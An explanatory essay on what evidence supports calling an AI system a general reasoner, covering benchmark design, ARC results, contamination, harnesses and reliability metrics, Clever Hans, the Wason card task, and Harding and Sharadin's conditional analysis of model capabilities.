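# General reasoner or reliable on some tasks: what evidence a claim of general capability needs

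## What it means to call a system a general reasoner

A general reasoner is a system that can reason step by step about kinds of problems it has not encountered before. In recent years, people have used the phrase mostly in arguments about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on vast amounts of text and images. Developers publish these models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but readers usually want to know how a model would do on problems outside the test. A high score can come from an ability that carries over to those problems, or from a test that happened to contain problems the model can solve. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in studying animals and people long before language models existed.

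An average score doesn't show whether a system's errors are spread across tasks or concentrated in one. Suppose two systems take a test of 1,000 problems, divided into ten *task families* of 100. A task family is a set of problems that require the same skill but differ in their details or difficulty, such as questions about a train timetable. Both systems score 90%, but System A misses ten problems in every family, while System B misses all 100 timetable problems and no others.

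Suppose someone picks one of the ten families at random and needs ten right answers in a row on new problems from it. System B succeeds 90% of the time. System A succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), if each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right. But A is better for a railway, because it gets most timetable questions right and B gets none. A's even record also gives some reason to expect about the same accuracy on an eleventh family that was not in the test. B failed one family completely, and we can't tell from its score which others it might fail.

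A's record is still ambiguous. Its misses may be the ten hardest problems in each family, which would mean that A fails above a certain difficulty. Or they may be a different ten each time A takes the test, in which case A can solve all the problems, but not consistently. Running the test again would help to show which explanation is right. B's score of zero in one family could reflect a missing skill, or a marking program that rejects the way B writes times of day.

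### A definition in two parts

The AI safety essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) defines general reasoning as careful, precise, step-by-step thinking, together with the ability to apply it in novel situations. It is possible to have one without the other. A chess program analyzes positions precisely but can't do a crossword, while a person may guess well in unfamiliar surroundings without working anything through. Other writers use "planning" to mean mainly step-by-step thinking. François Chollet, the AI researcher whose puzzles are discussed below, uses "intelligence" to mean mainly the ability to handle novel situations.

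Eggsyntax was not satisfied with this and later tried to split the term into components, starting with deduction (working out what follows from given facts), induction (getting from cases to a rule) and abduction (getting from an observation to a likely explanation). A general reasoner would do all three carefully, with few avoidable errors, in new domains, and would use them to build a consistent internal model of whatever it was reasoning about. One reader objected that people make many errors and get by because they can tell, better than chance, when they are right. Eggsyntax conceded that accuracy and consistency are partly matters of scale, and also came to doubt that an internal model was necessary, since a reasoner could in principle go from one deduction to the next without any overall picture. The two-part version is easier to test anyway, because an examiner can choose unfamiliar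 problems and look at the steps, while answers alone give only indirect evidence of an internal model.

Generality is a matter of degree, and human generality has limits. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe. It has the same rules as the ordinary game, but the board has 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines instead of nine cells and eight lines. Hardly anyone could play it in their head without long training, yet nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Problems far from human experience feel like tricks that shouldn't count, while any general intelligence seems obliged to solve the familiar ones. Machines are seldom judged as leniently. A fair question about either people or machines is therefore how wide a range of problems they can solve, how hard those problems can be, and how much help they need.

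### From one solved problem to a general claim

The weakest claim is that a system solved a particular problem. This describes *performance*, which is what a system does in given conditions, and a single right answer may be luck. *Competence* is the underlying ability, and a *capability* is a lasting ability to do something, as opposed to having done it once.

A stronger claim is that the system solves this task family up to a stated difficulty, under stated conditions and with a stated reliability. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read a school problem to Chollet in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. In a class of thirty students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? The answer is eleven. A *variant* changes the surface details of the problem but keeps the skill and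 difficulty the same. It could ask about sixty apples, of which a fifth are red, a third green and a tenth yellow. *Difficulty* is how much a problem demands of the solver, and it goes up if the class has eight age groups or if some groups overlap.

A task's difficulty is best measured independently of whether the system under test fails it. One possible measure is how long people take to solve it. In Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average human times of about 30 seconds per puzzle for the first edition and about 300 seconds for the second.

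*Background conditions* are everything about a test except the problem itself, including the wording, the time limit, the tools and the number of tries. For an AI model they include the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated calls. These conditions can change a score greatly. The third edition of ARC is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with an adapter that let the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% in the standard harness. Neither is the model's "real" score, because each measures the model in a particular set-up.

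*Elicitation* is the effort to get a system to show what it can do, through prompting, examples, tools or further training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Poetiq put a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that made it check and revise its answers. The harness raised accuracy on the second edition of ARC from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A claim that the model "can" solve such puzzles should include that cost.

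Reliability needs its own measure. Researchers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds and *pass^k* for the chance that all k succeed. If a system has an independent 90% chance of success on each try, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is about 66%. If it instead always solves the same nine problems in ten and always fails the other one, pass@4 and pass^4 both average 90%. A single run can't distinguish these two cases, so it can't resolve the same ambiguity in System A's record.

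To call a system a "general reasoner" is to make the strongest claim, that it will do as well in families of problems nobody has tested. No finite test proves this, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose testers draw ten families at random from a larger pool and the system passes all ten. If it would fail a quarter of the families in the pool, it would still pass all ten about once in eighteen such tests. Including a hundred problems from each family does not change this, because the sample size for this purpose is the number of families. Even if the system passed a hundred families, it could still fail a few per cent of the pool. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because there is no pool of all kinds of problem to draw from at random.

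In the interview with Patel, Chollet argued that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a system trained on millions of them has seen "zero percent of the total space". Any finite set of right answers could have come from a large enough collection of stored methods, each fitted to one kind of problem. Tests can still provide evidence, because success on a family of tasks that the developers could not have prepared for is much more likely if the system can reason than if it only has stored methods. Repeated successes of this kind justify more confidence that the system can reason, but they never prove it. Failure on one family isn't decisive either, because it refutes only the claim that the system can reason about everything, which is also false of people.

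### Two ways to be wrong

A tester can credit a system with an ability it lacks, or deny it an ability it has.

Systems usually get undeserved credit through *contamination*, which means that test problems, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. Keeping the test private gives only limited protection, because a developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results until little in the benchmark is unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the first two editions of ARC, whether intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours using ARC's own code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The trace is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how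 much that material raised the model's score.

The remedy is to test *out of distribution*, on problems that differ from the training data in a way that matters for solving them. If a system was trained to add only three-digit numbers, nine-digit sums are out of distribution. Three-digit sums about pears instead of apples are not, because the change of fruit doesn't affect how to solve them.

A system can also get undeserved credit when nothing has leaked. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a mathematics exam in difficult English has low construct validity for pupils who are still learning English. *PotARCin* (2026) raises doubts about the construct validity of the first edition of ARC, where AI systems now score close to the maximum. A correct grid is supposed to show that the solver has acquired a rule. A solver that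 has acquired the rule should also be able to use it in closely related applications, but the original test doesn't check for that.

A weak set-up can lead to the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at small puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model kept working out each game afresh. When its reasoning was kept and the old record summarised, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. But Chollet, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted general-purpose settings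 that every customer can use as fair, and ruled out only harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. That seems the right place to draw the line, because a harness with the answers built in would bring back the first mistake.

### Where the question stands

As of December 2026, there is striking evidence on both sides of the argument over whether AI systems are general reasoners. Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the company has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Yet models of the same generation can miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that the best of them still fail some elementary tasks when they have to get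 every repetition and every variant right. Findings that models can't do something can also go out of date within months. The leading models scored below 1% on the third edition of ARC in March, but by September one had reached 62.7% in a harness that lets a model carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results don't contradict each other, because the proof is evidence that a model can solve an extremely hard problem in one field, while the miscounted mugs are evidence about reliability in another.

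Chollet took the best-known sceptical position in 2024. He told Patel that language models store small solution programs and fetch the one that fits, which looks like reasoning. The kind of reasoning he cared about is putting together a new program on the spot. Patel replied that bigger models seemed to pick up increasingly general patterns, and asked whether that was intelligence. Chollet said no, because general intelligence is not a long list of skills. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to something truly new to it.

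Chollet has since changed his view somewhat. In January 2025, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, he wrote that a system which passes the first edition of ARC shows something beyond memorised skill, though the pass "says rather little" about how much. A year later Chollet and colleagues argued that models do reason, but reliably only where their training covers the subject and the answers can be checked. The Riemann proof fits that description fairly well, since mathematics has a vast literature and proofs can be checked by software. Their contrast with people is less convincing. They say that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge in the same way, but Chollet himself had told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory, and seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe suggests that people also reason much less well about unfamiliar problems.

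Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, writes in The Batch (2025) that LLMs are general, "but not that general". They do far more than earlier programs built for one task. But when a laboratory wants a model to do well in a narrow area of finance, or to use a web browser, its staff often have to prepare specialised data or build simulated environments for practice, whereas a person generalises further from much less. Ng's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people also spend years drilling algebra before they can do calculus, and a model trained piecemeal might still have learned something that transfers.

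Eggsyntax was undecided in 2024 but changed position after newer models overcame the failures that had seemed most telling. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the introduction to a later series of essays, eggsyntax sees no fundamental architectural limit that would stop LLMs from reaching human-level generality, and gives an 80% chance that they will become able to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people if progress continues as expected. This forecast is about what LLMs can become, so it is compatible with Ng's description of how uneven their progress has been.

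The remaining disagreement between eggsyntax and Chollet is largely about what "novel" means. Chollet wants to see systems adapt to tasks that are new relative to their training data. Looking back on the 2024 essay eighteen months later, eggsyntax knew of no good account of what counts as inside or outside the distribution for models trained on so much text. Without one, a sceptic can attribute almost any success to the training data, while an enthusiast can call the same success new.

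## Clever Hans and the Wason card task: success without the ability, failure with it

The best-known case of undeserved credit is that of a horse called Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing Hans to visitors after teaching him for four years with methods borrowed from elementary schools. When someone asked for a sum, a date or the number of people in the yard, Hans tapped the answer with his right forefoot. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely.

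That September thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on the horse. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reprints it with extracts from their records. The men wanted to know whether the questioner was helping Hans on purpose, so each of them watched a different part of von Osten's body while the horse worked. They saw no signals, and their report ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind. But watching could rule out only signals that the men were able to see. Many people took the report to mean that the horse could think, a question the commission had not tried to answer.

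The commission tried one better test, in which someone gave Hans a number while von Osten was indoors, and von Osten then came out and asked for a calculation with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. But other people in the yard may have had that number in mind, so the test couldn't show where Hans had got it.

### What Pfungst did

Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments that settled the matter that October and November. He compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't. To test reading, he had cards held up so that only the horse could see the numerals. To test addition, he had von Osten whisper one number into the horse's ear and whispered another himself, so that only Hans could know the total. He mixed in trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so that von Osten's supporters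 couldn't explain the failures by saying that Hans was tired or out of sorts.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Across all tests of this kind, Hans got 90 to 100% right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner didn't. Popular accounts often give 89% and 6% instead. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, blames the drop to 6% on von Osten not knowing the answer. Those figures come from a different experiment, in which Pfungst put large blinkers on the horse. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. The questioner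 asked once from out of sight, then stepped forward and asked again, so Hans wore the blinkers in both conditions and their discomfort can't explain the failures.

An earlier test with smaller blinkers nearly led to the wrong conclusion that seeing the questioner didn't matter much. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse couldn't see, so Hans appeared to succeed about half the time without seeing the questioner.

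Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. People who have just asked a horse to tap tend to lean forward slightly to watch its hoof, and Hans started tapping when they did. When he reached the expected number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and neither did Pfungst until he discovered the same movements in himself. Two observers each timed the movements with a stopwatch to check that the head moved before the hoof. The order was clear when Pfungst or the explorer Carl Georg Schillings asked the questions, but less clear with von Osten, whose movements were smaller.

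Then Pfungst made the movements deliberately. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. When the problem and the posture called for different numbers, Hans followed the posture. This is better evidence than his failures in blinkers, which would also fit a horse that could add but became nervous when it couldn't see a familiar person. His accuracy also depended on distance, as expected with a small visual signal. He stayed accurate at up to three and a half metres, but beyond four and a half he got nothing right.

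Testers should remove the suspected cue and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If Pfungst had also made the sums harder or changed the reward when he used a questioner who didn't know the answer, any of these changes might have caused Hans's failures.

The experiments show that Hans had not learned to count, but Stumpf went too far in what he concluded from this. He wrote that if such patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thinking, this supported the old view that animals up to and including the hoofed ones were incapable of it. But Hans had little reason to learn to count, because von Osten gave him a carrot for stopping at the right tap, and he could do that by watching von Osten. Another kind of training might have turned out differently.

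### Four cards on a table

People can fail a reasoning test even when it is hard to believe they lack the ability it tests. The standard example is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

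Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The A and the 7 therefore need to be turned, because the A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can be left alone because the rule doesn't cover consonants. The 4 can be left too, though it is tempting to turn, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its back.

Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five got the problem right. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that 46% chose A and 4, 33% chose A alone, and barely 10% of Wason's participants overall found the answer. Reading "if" as working in both directions, so that even numbers must also have vowels behind them, would not make A and 4 the right choice, because all four cards could then break the rule. Even when Wason told people not to assume the reverse of the rule, and gave examples and explanations, very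 few got it completely right, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. If the four cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, the officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to A and 7. According to Nautilus, 75% of the subjects got this version right.

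### Why the beer is easier

The two versions have the same logical form, but the beer version has familiar content, its rule concerns what people may do rather than how things are, and the officer is looking for offenders rather than judging whether the rule is true. Because these features changed together, the higher success rate doesn't show which change mattered, and psychologists have argued about it ever since. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises sixteen theories of the task.

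One explanation is familiarity. People remember meeting the rule, or someone breaking it, and answer from memory. Some of the best evidence comes from a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes, which Britain charged at different rates. British subjects had done well with it, but Griggs and Cox tried the same material on Americans and did not get the improvement, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts. If familiarity fully explains the results, people have little general ability to reason with conditionals and rely on remembered cases instead. Chollet said roughly the same of language models in 2024.

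Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed an explanation between memory and logic, in which people learn general schemas for permission and obligation, such as "if you want to do this, you must first satisfy that", and learn what counts as a violation. Someone with such a schema could handle an unfamiliar permission rule, but the schema wouldn't help them with a rule about vowels and even numbers. This would be a real ability that carries over to new problems, though only within one broad kind.

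Leda Cosmides later suggested a narrower ability to detect cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. On her account, human evolution favoured anyone who could spot them. Success on a drinking rule fits both this account and the permission schema, so it can't decide between them. A safety rule might, such as "If you handle this chemical, you must wear gloves." This is a permission rule, but a worker who ignores it is being careless and isn't cheating anybody, so success on it would favour schemas over cheat detection.

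Other theories are more compatible with a general ability. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports a meta-analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird of 228 experiments. In their account, people intuitively pick the cards that match the rule (A and 4), but look for possible counterexamples when they deliberate. People would then have the ability to find the 7 but often not use it, and the right instructions or content might lead them to use it.

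Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater dispute how the task is marked. In *Optimal data selection*, they judge each card by how much one should expect to learn from turning it over, and by that standard the most common choices are rational. Suppose inspectors suspect that if a house has lead pipes, its children fall ill, and suppose that both lead pipes and illness are rare. If the inspectors visit healthy families, they will find copper pipes almost every time and learn very little. They would learn more by starting with the houses that have lead pipes and with the sick children, which correspond to the A and 4 cards. This seems a good account of how people test suspicions in ordinary life. It is less convincing as a defence of the students, because Wason's rule covered only the four cards and nothing behind the 4 could break it. It may still explain why they picked the 4, if they applied a sensible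 habit to an unusual problem.

The dispute matters to anyone building a test because it affects what counts as a variant. Logically, the beer problem is the card problem with new surface details, so a person who solves one and fails the other looks inconsistent. If Cheng and Holyoak are right, the two problems belong to different task families, and the person consistently has one skill and lacks another. Logical form alone doesn't determine which problems require the same skill. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models also reason better with some content than with other content of the same form. Anyone who concludes from this that the models can't reason would have to conclude the same about Wason's students.

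### Comparing people and machines fairly

Few people would draw that conclusion about the students, and their reluctance suggests a common bias. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. A critic who faults a model for missing the 7 has probably forgotten that people often miss it too.

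Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to correct for this. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them objects that seemed to float unsupported, a test that needs no grip, the babies stared longer, as if surprised.

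Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and draws his advice mostly from studies of image recognition. He suggests, for example, giving the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a neural network classifies it as a dog. Some took this as proof that networks process images very differently from people, but much of the apparent difference came from the eye. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, an alteration fooled the networks only if it added features that also looked doglike to people. People who saw the altered pictures only briefly also took the cat for a dog.

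Experimenters can also give people the machine's limits. Networks had labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they had to choose from a fixed list and could not answer "grey stripes". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice of labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Sometimes people and machines need different versions of the task. People can recognise a cropped photograph down to a certain size and then suddenly can't. Networks seemed to get worse gradually when the crops were chosen to suit people, but they showed the same sudden drop when the crops were chosen to suit networks.

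The same problem arises with the instructions given to language models. In "the keys that the guard beside the doors carries are heavy", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the two nouns between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences like this better than language models did. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

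Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake behind the first result "auxiliary oversight", which means treating a failure as proof of missing competence when something else about the test caused it. One cause is an extra demand in the task. A model may give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet do worse when a prompt asks which sentence is better English, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it. Another cause is too little computation. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write out its steps. Millière and Rathkopf also criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be general. A system can add if it has learned a general procedure for addition, even a strange one, but not if it only looks up stored sums and gives answers that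 seem human.

### When allowances become excuses

If a tester can put any failure down to wording, nerves or lack of time, no result will ever count against the claim of competence. Von Osten gave the commission an excuse of this kind, warning that Hans would notice when his master didn't know the number and might play a prank. Stumpf expected defenders to say that Pfungst's experiments had spoiled the horse's ability to think, and he answered that Hans was still solving problems for von Osten in public as brilliantly as ever.

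That excuse was at least testable, because it predicted something that didn't happen. Others can be made testable in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf require that an extra demand lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Their hardest example is a dispute about letter puzzles, such as what M N O P becomes if A B C D becomes A B C E. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on these puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

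It is debatable whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is separate from analogy, but the reply can be tested. A model held back by counting should also fail when it only has to name the letter two places after a given one in the shuffled alphabet, and it should solve the analogies once a tool does the counting. If it can find the letters and still fails the analogies, counting was not the obstacle. It helps if the tester names the obstacle in advance, since one can always find some obstacle after a failure.

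The help must not supply the answer, as the questioner's cues did for Hans. Pfungst's trick of giving the wrong signal can test for this. If the examples in a prompt only show a model what the task is, the model should still answer correctly when they favour a wrong answer, for instance when the correct verb in every example is plural and the new sentence needs a singular. If it copies the plural, the examples were supplying the answer. Lampinen's results on more deeply nested sentences are some evidence against simple copying, but misleading examples would test for it more directly.

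A subject can also keep failing after researchers have allowed for its limitations. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the language's grammar. Firestone makes a similar case about image-recognition networks that Junkyung Kim and colleagues tested in 2018. The networks had to classify two simple shapes as the same or different. Blurred vision didn't explain their failures, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can make comparisons of this sort. On one problem people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Another kind of network might do better, and these might succeed on a fairer test. But anyone who still credits them with the ability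 now has to say what was wrong with the test and show that they succeed once it is fixed.

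## Harding and Sharadin's account of what it is to have a capability

Judging whether a test was too easy or too harsh requires some idea of what it means to have the ability being tested. Philosophers have argued about this for more than a century, mostly with people in mind. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) adapt one of the older answers to AI models, using language models as their main example.

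Harding and Sharadin start from a deliberately naive test. The tester picks one problem that calls for the ability, fixes one set of background conditions and runs the model once. The tester then concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. Even with a well-chosen problem, this test can go wrong in three ways, and each suggests a condition a better account should meet.

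### What one trial can't show

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin correctly identifies one forgery, but a coin toss would have been right half the time, so the tester needs to see whether he is right across many vases. This is the condition of *reliability*, which holds that the more reliably someone succeeds, the stronger the evidence of ability.

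Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM could produce any answer a real language model gives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 tries. One such accident would not show that UNIFORM can answer questions.

Yet in one sense, anyone who does something must have been able to do it. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern describes a conflict between this idea and the equally natural idea that ability requires control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports a distinction that eases the conflict. A person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a "simple" sense, but had no "intentional" ability to do it, because that requires some control over the result. Claims about AI models need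 something like the intentional sense, since users want to know what will happen next time.

Testing Kevin on many vases is still not enough if the room is dark or he is distracted, because he may do badly despite knowing about vases. The second condition is therefore to distinguish *competence* from *performance*, so that one bad performance doesn't settle whether he has the ability. A poor prompt or an awkward answer format may similarly keep a language model from showing an ability it has.

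*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case at Baidu in which further training improved a model on nearly every benchmark but cut its score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, by 47%. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training set-up had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. The engineers restored that signal without changing the training data, and the BBH score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further training, so the earlier drop was not a loss of reasoning.

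Now suppose the light is good and Kevin gets almost every vase right. He may have memorised the labels of these vases earlier. Or he may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn. His successes would then be coincidental, because he would be doing something else that happens to give the right answers. The third condition, *non-coincidence*, requires an account to explain why such successes aren't evidence of the ability and to give testers a way to spot them.

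The equivalent for a language model is being told to output 57 whatever the question, then being asked for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Real cases are less obvious. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Tom McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. A model using that shortcut would accept that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". BERT did worse on examples the researchers built so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

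### The orthodox analysis

Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers already work with a definition that meets the first two conditions. On this definition, a model can do something if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across a range of problems. A single lucky answer is therefore not enough to show an ability. A model that fails on one prompt may still have the ability, because a better prompt may exist.

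They call this the "orthodox" analysis, a label from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's *Agentive Modals* (2016). That paper uses it for the view that "she can do it" means, roughly, that her doing it is compatible with certain facts about her and her situation. In the paper's counterexample, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her hitting it is compatible with all the facts about her, so the view wrongly implies that her boast is clearly true.

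Susie is not a counterexample to the version of the analysis that AI researchers use, because it requires reliable success, but Kevin is, because he has memorised the vases and is right whenever the lights are on. The model told to output 57 is a less direct counterexample than it looks, because it would get 24 + 34 wrong. But Harding and Sharadin count any rule for turning a problem into an input as a prompting strategy, including one that writes the correct sum into the instruction every time. The model would be told to output 57 before being given 23 + 34, and 58 before being given 24 + 34. A model that could only copy would then get every sum right, much as Clever Hans did when his questioner knew the answer, so on the orthodox analysis it could add.

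### Adding an "if"

Harding and Sharadin draw on an older idea, the conditional analysis of ability, which says that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. It fits Susie's case better because, as Mandelkern and colleagues point out, whether she can hit the bullseye is as unclear as whether she would hit it if she tried.

Harding and Sharadin put this conditional inside the orthodox analysis. They define a model as able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, this holds reliably across problems: *if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X*. They use "trying" as shorthand for the italicized "if" clause, and call the full definition the conditional analysis of model abilities.

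To make "directed at" precise, Harding and Sharadin rely on the fact that a good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different. If a model answered 57 because it was adding 23 and 34, then a different number should have led to a different answer, while a different wording of the same sum should have made no difference. In the resulting test, the output has to change when the tester alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't.

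The output doesn't have to be right for a model to count as trying. Suppose a model wrongly answers 56 to an addition problem containing 23, gives a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and still answers 56 when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. By this test, it is trying to add and failing.

### Two-digit addition, step by step

The full procedure for addition goes like this:

1. Decide what counts as a problem and as success. The problems here are pairs of positive two-digit numbers, of which there are 8,100, and success is giving their sum.
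2. Choose several sets of background conditions. One might simply ask "What is 23 + 34?" Another might show worked examples before the question, and a third might let the model write out its steps.
3. Run many of the problems under each set of conditions.
4. Check each output for trying, using a check fixed in advance. Change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and see whether it stays at 57. Discard every output that fails.
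5. Work out how often the remaining outputs are right. If the model is reliably right under at least one set of conditions, it can add two-digit numbers. If there is no such set, it can't.

Step 4 rules out the copying model, which still answers 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24 and leaves the instruction alone. The tester can confirm that the model was copying by changing the 57 in the instruction and checking whether the answer changes to match. Step 4 also catches a model told to give a random number from 50 to 60, because its answer will usually change when only the wording does. There is a one in eleven chance that it gives the same answer after a rewording, so several rewordings are safer than one.

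But inconsistent answers are also a symptom of weak ability, and step 4 discards them. A model might solve 60 sums in 100 and guess wildly at the other 40. Its guesses will mostly change when the wording changes, so the tester will throw them out, leaving a nearly perfect record. Harding and Sharadin partly foresee this, warning that the evidence is weaker the more outputs the tester has rejected. A published result should therefore give both the share of problems the model tried and its success rate on them.

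It also matters which changes a tester makes to a question. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses a formula from Newton's laws that ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If a tester changes the time from two seconds to three and both times are in the table, both systems give a new answer. The tester can tell them apart only by using a time that isn't in the table.

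Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, it would be fair to credit him with the ability. By the same reasoning, a model that had stored a complete table of all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf, who require a general procedure, would deny that it could add. Both verdicts are defensible if the claim is worded carefully, because the model could answer every two-digit problem but would fail at any other, such as 123 + 234.

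Harding and Sharadin offer the two-part test as one way among others to detect trying. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so researchers have almost nothing irrelevant to vary. When two explanations predict the same outputs in every condition, behaviour can't distinguish them, and researchers may have to look at the model's internal workings.

### Where the model ends

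The definition mentions a model and its background conditions, so applying it requires distinguishing the two. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which is fixed by the design of the network and the numbers learned in training. The function takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Other software cuts the text into tokens and uses the scores to pick the next token. Harding and Sharadin count this software as part of the background conditions, along with prompts, content filters and tools.

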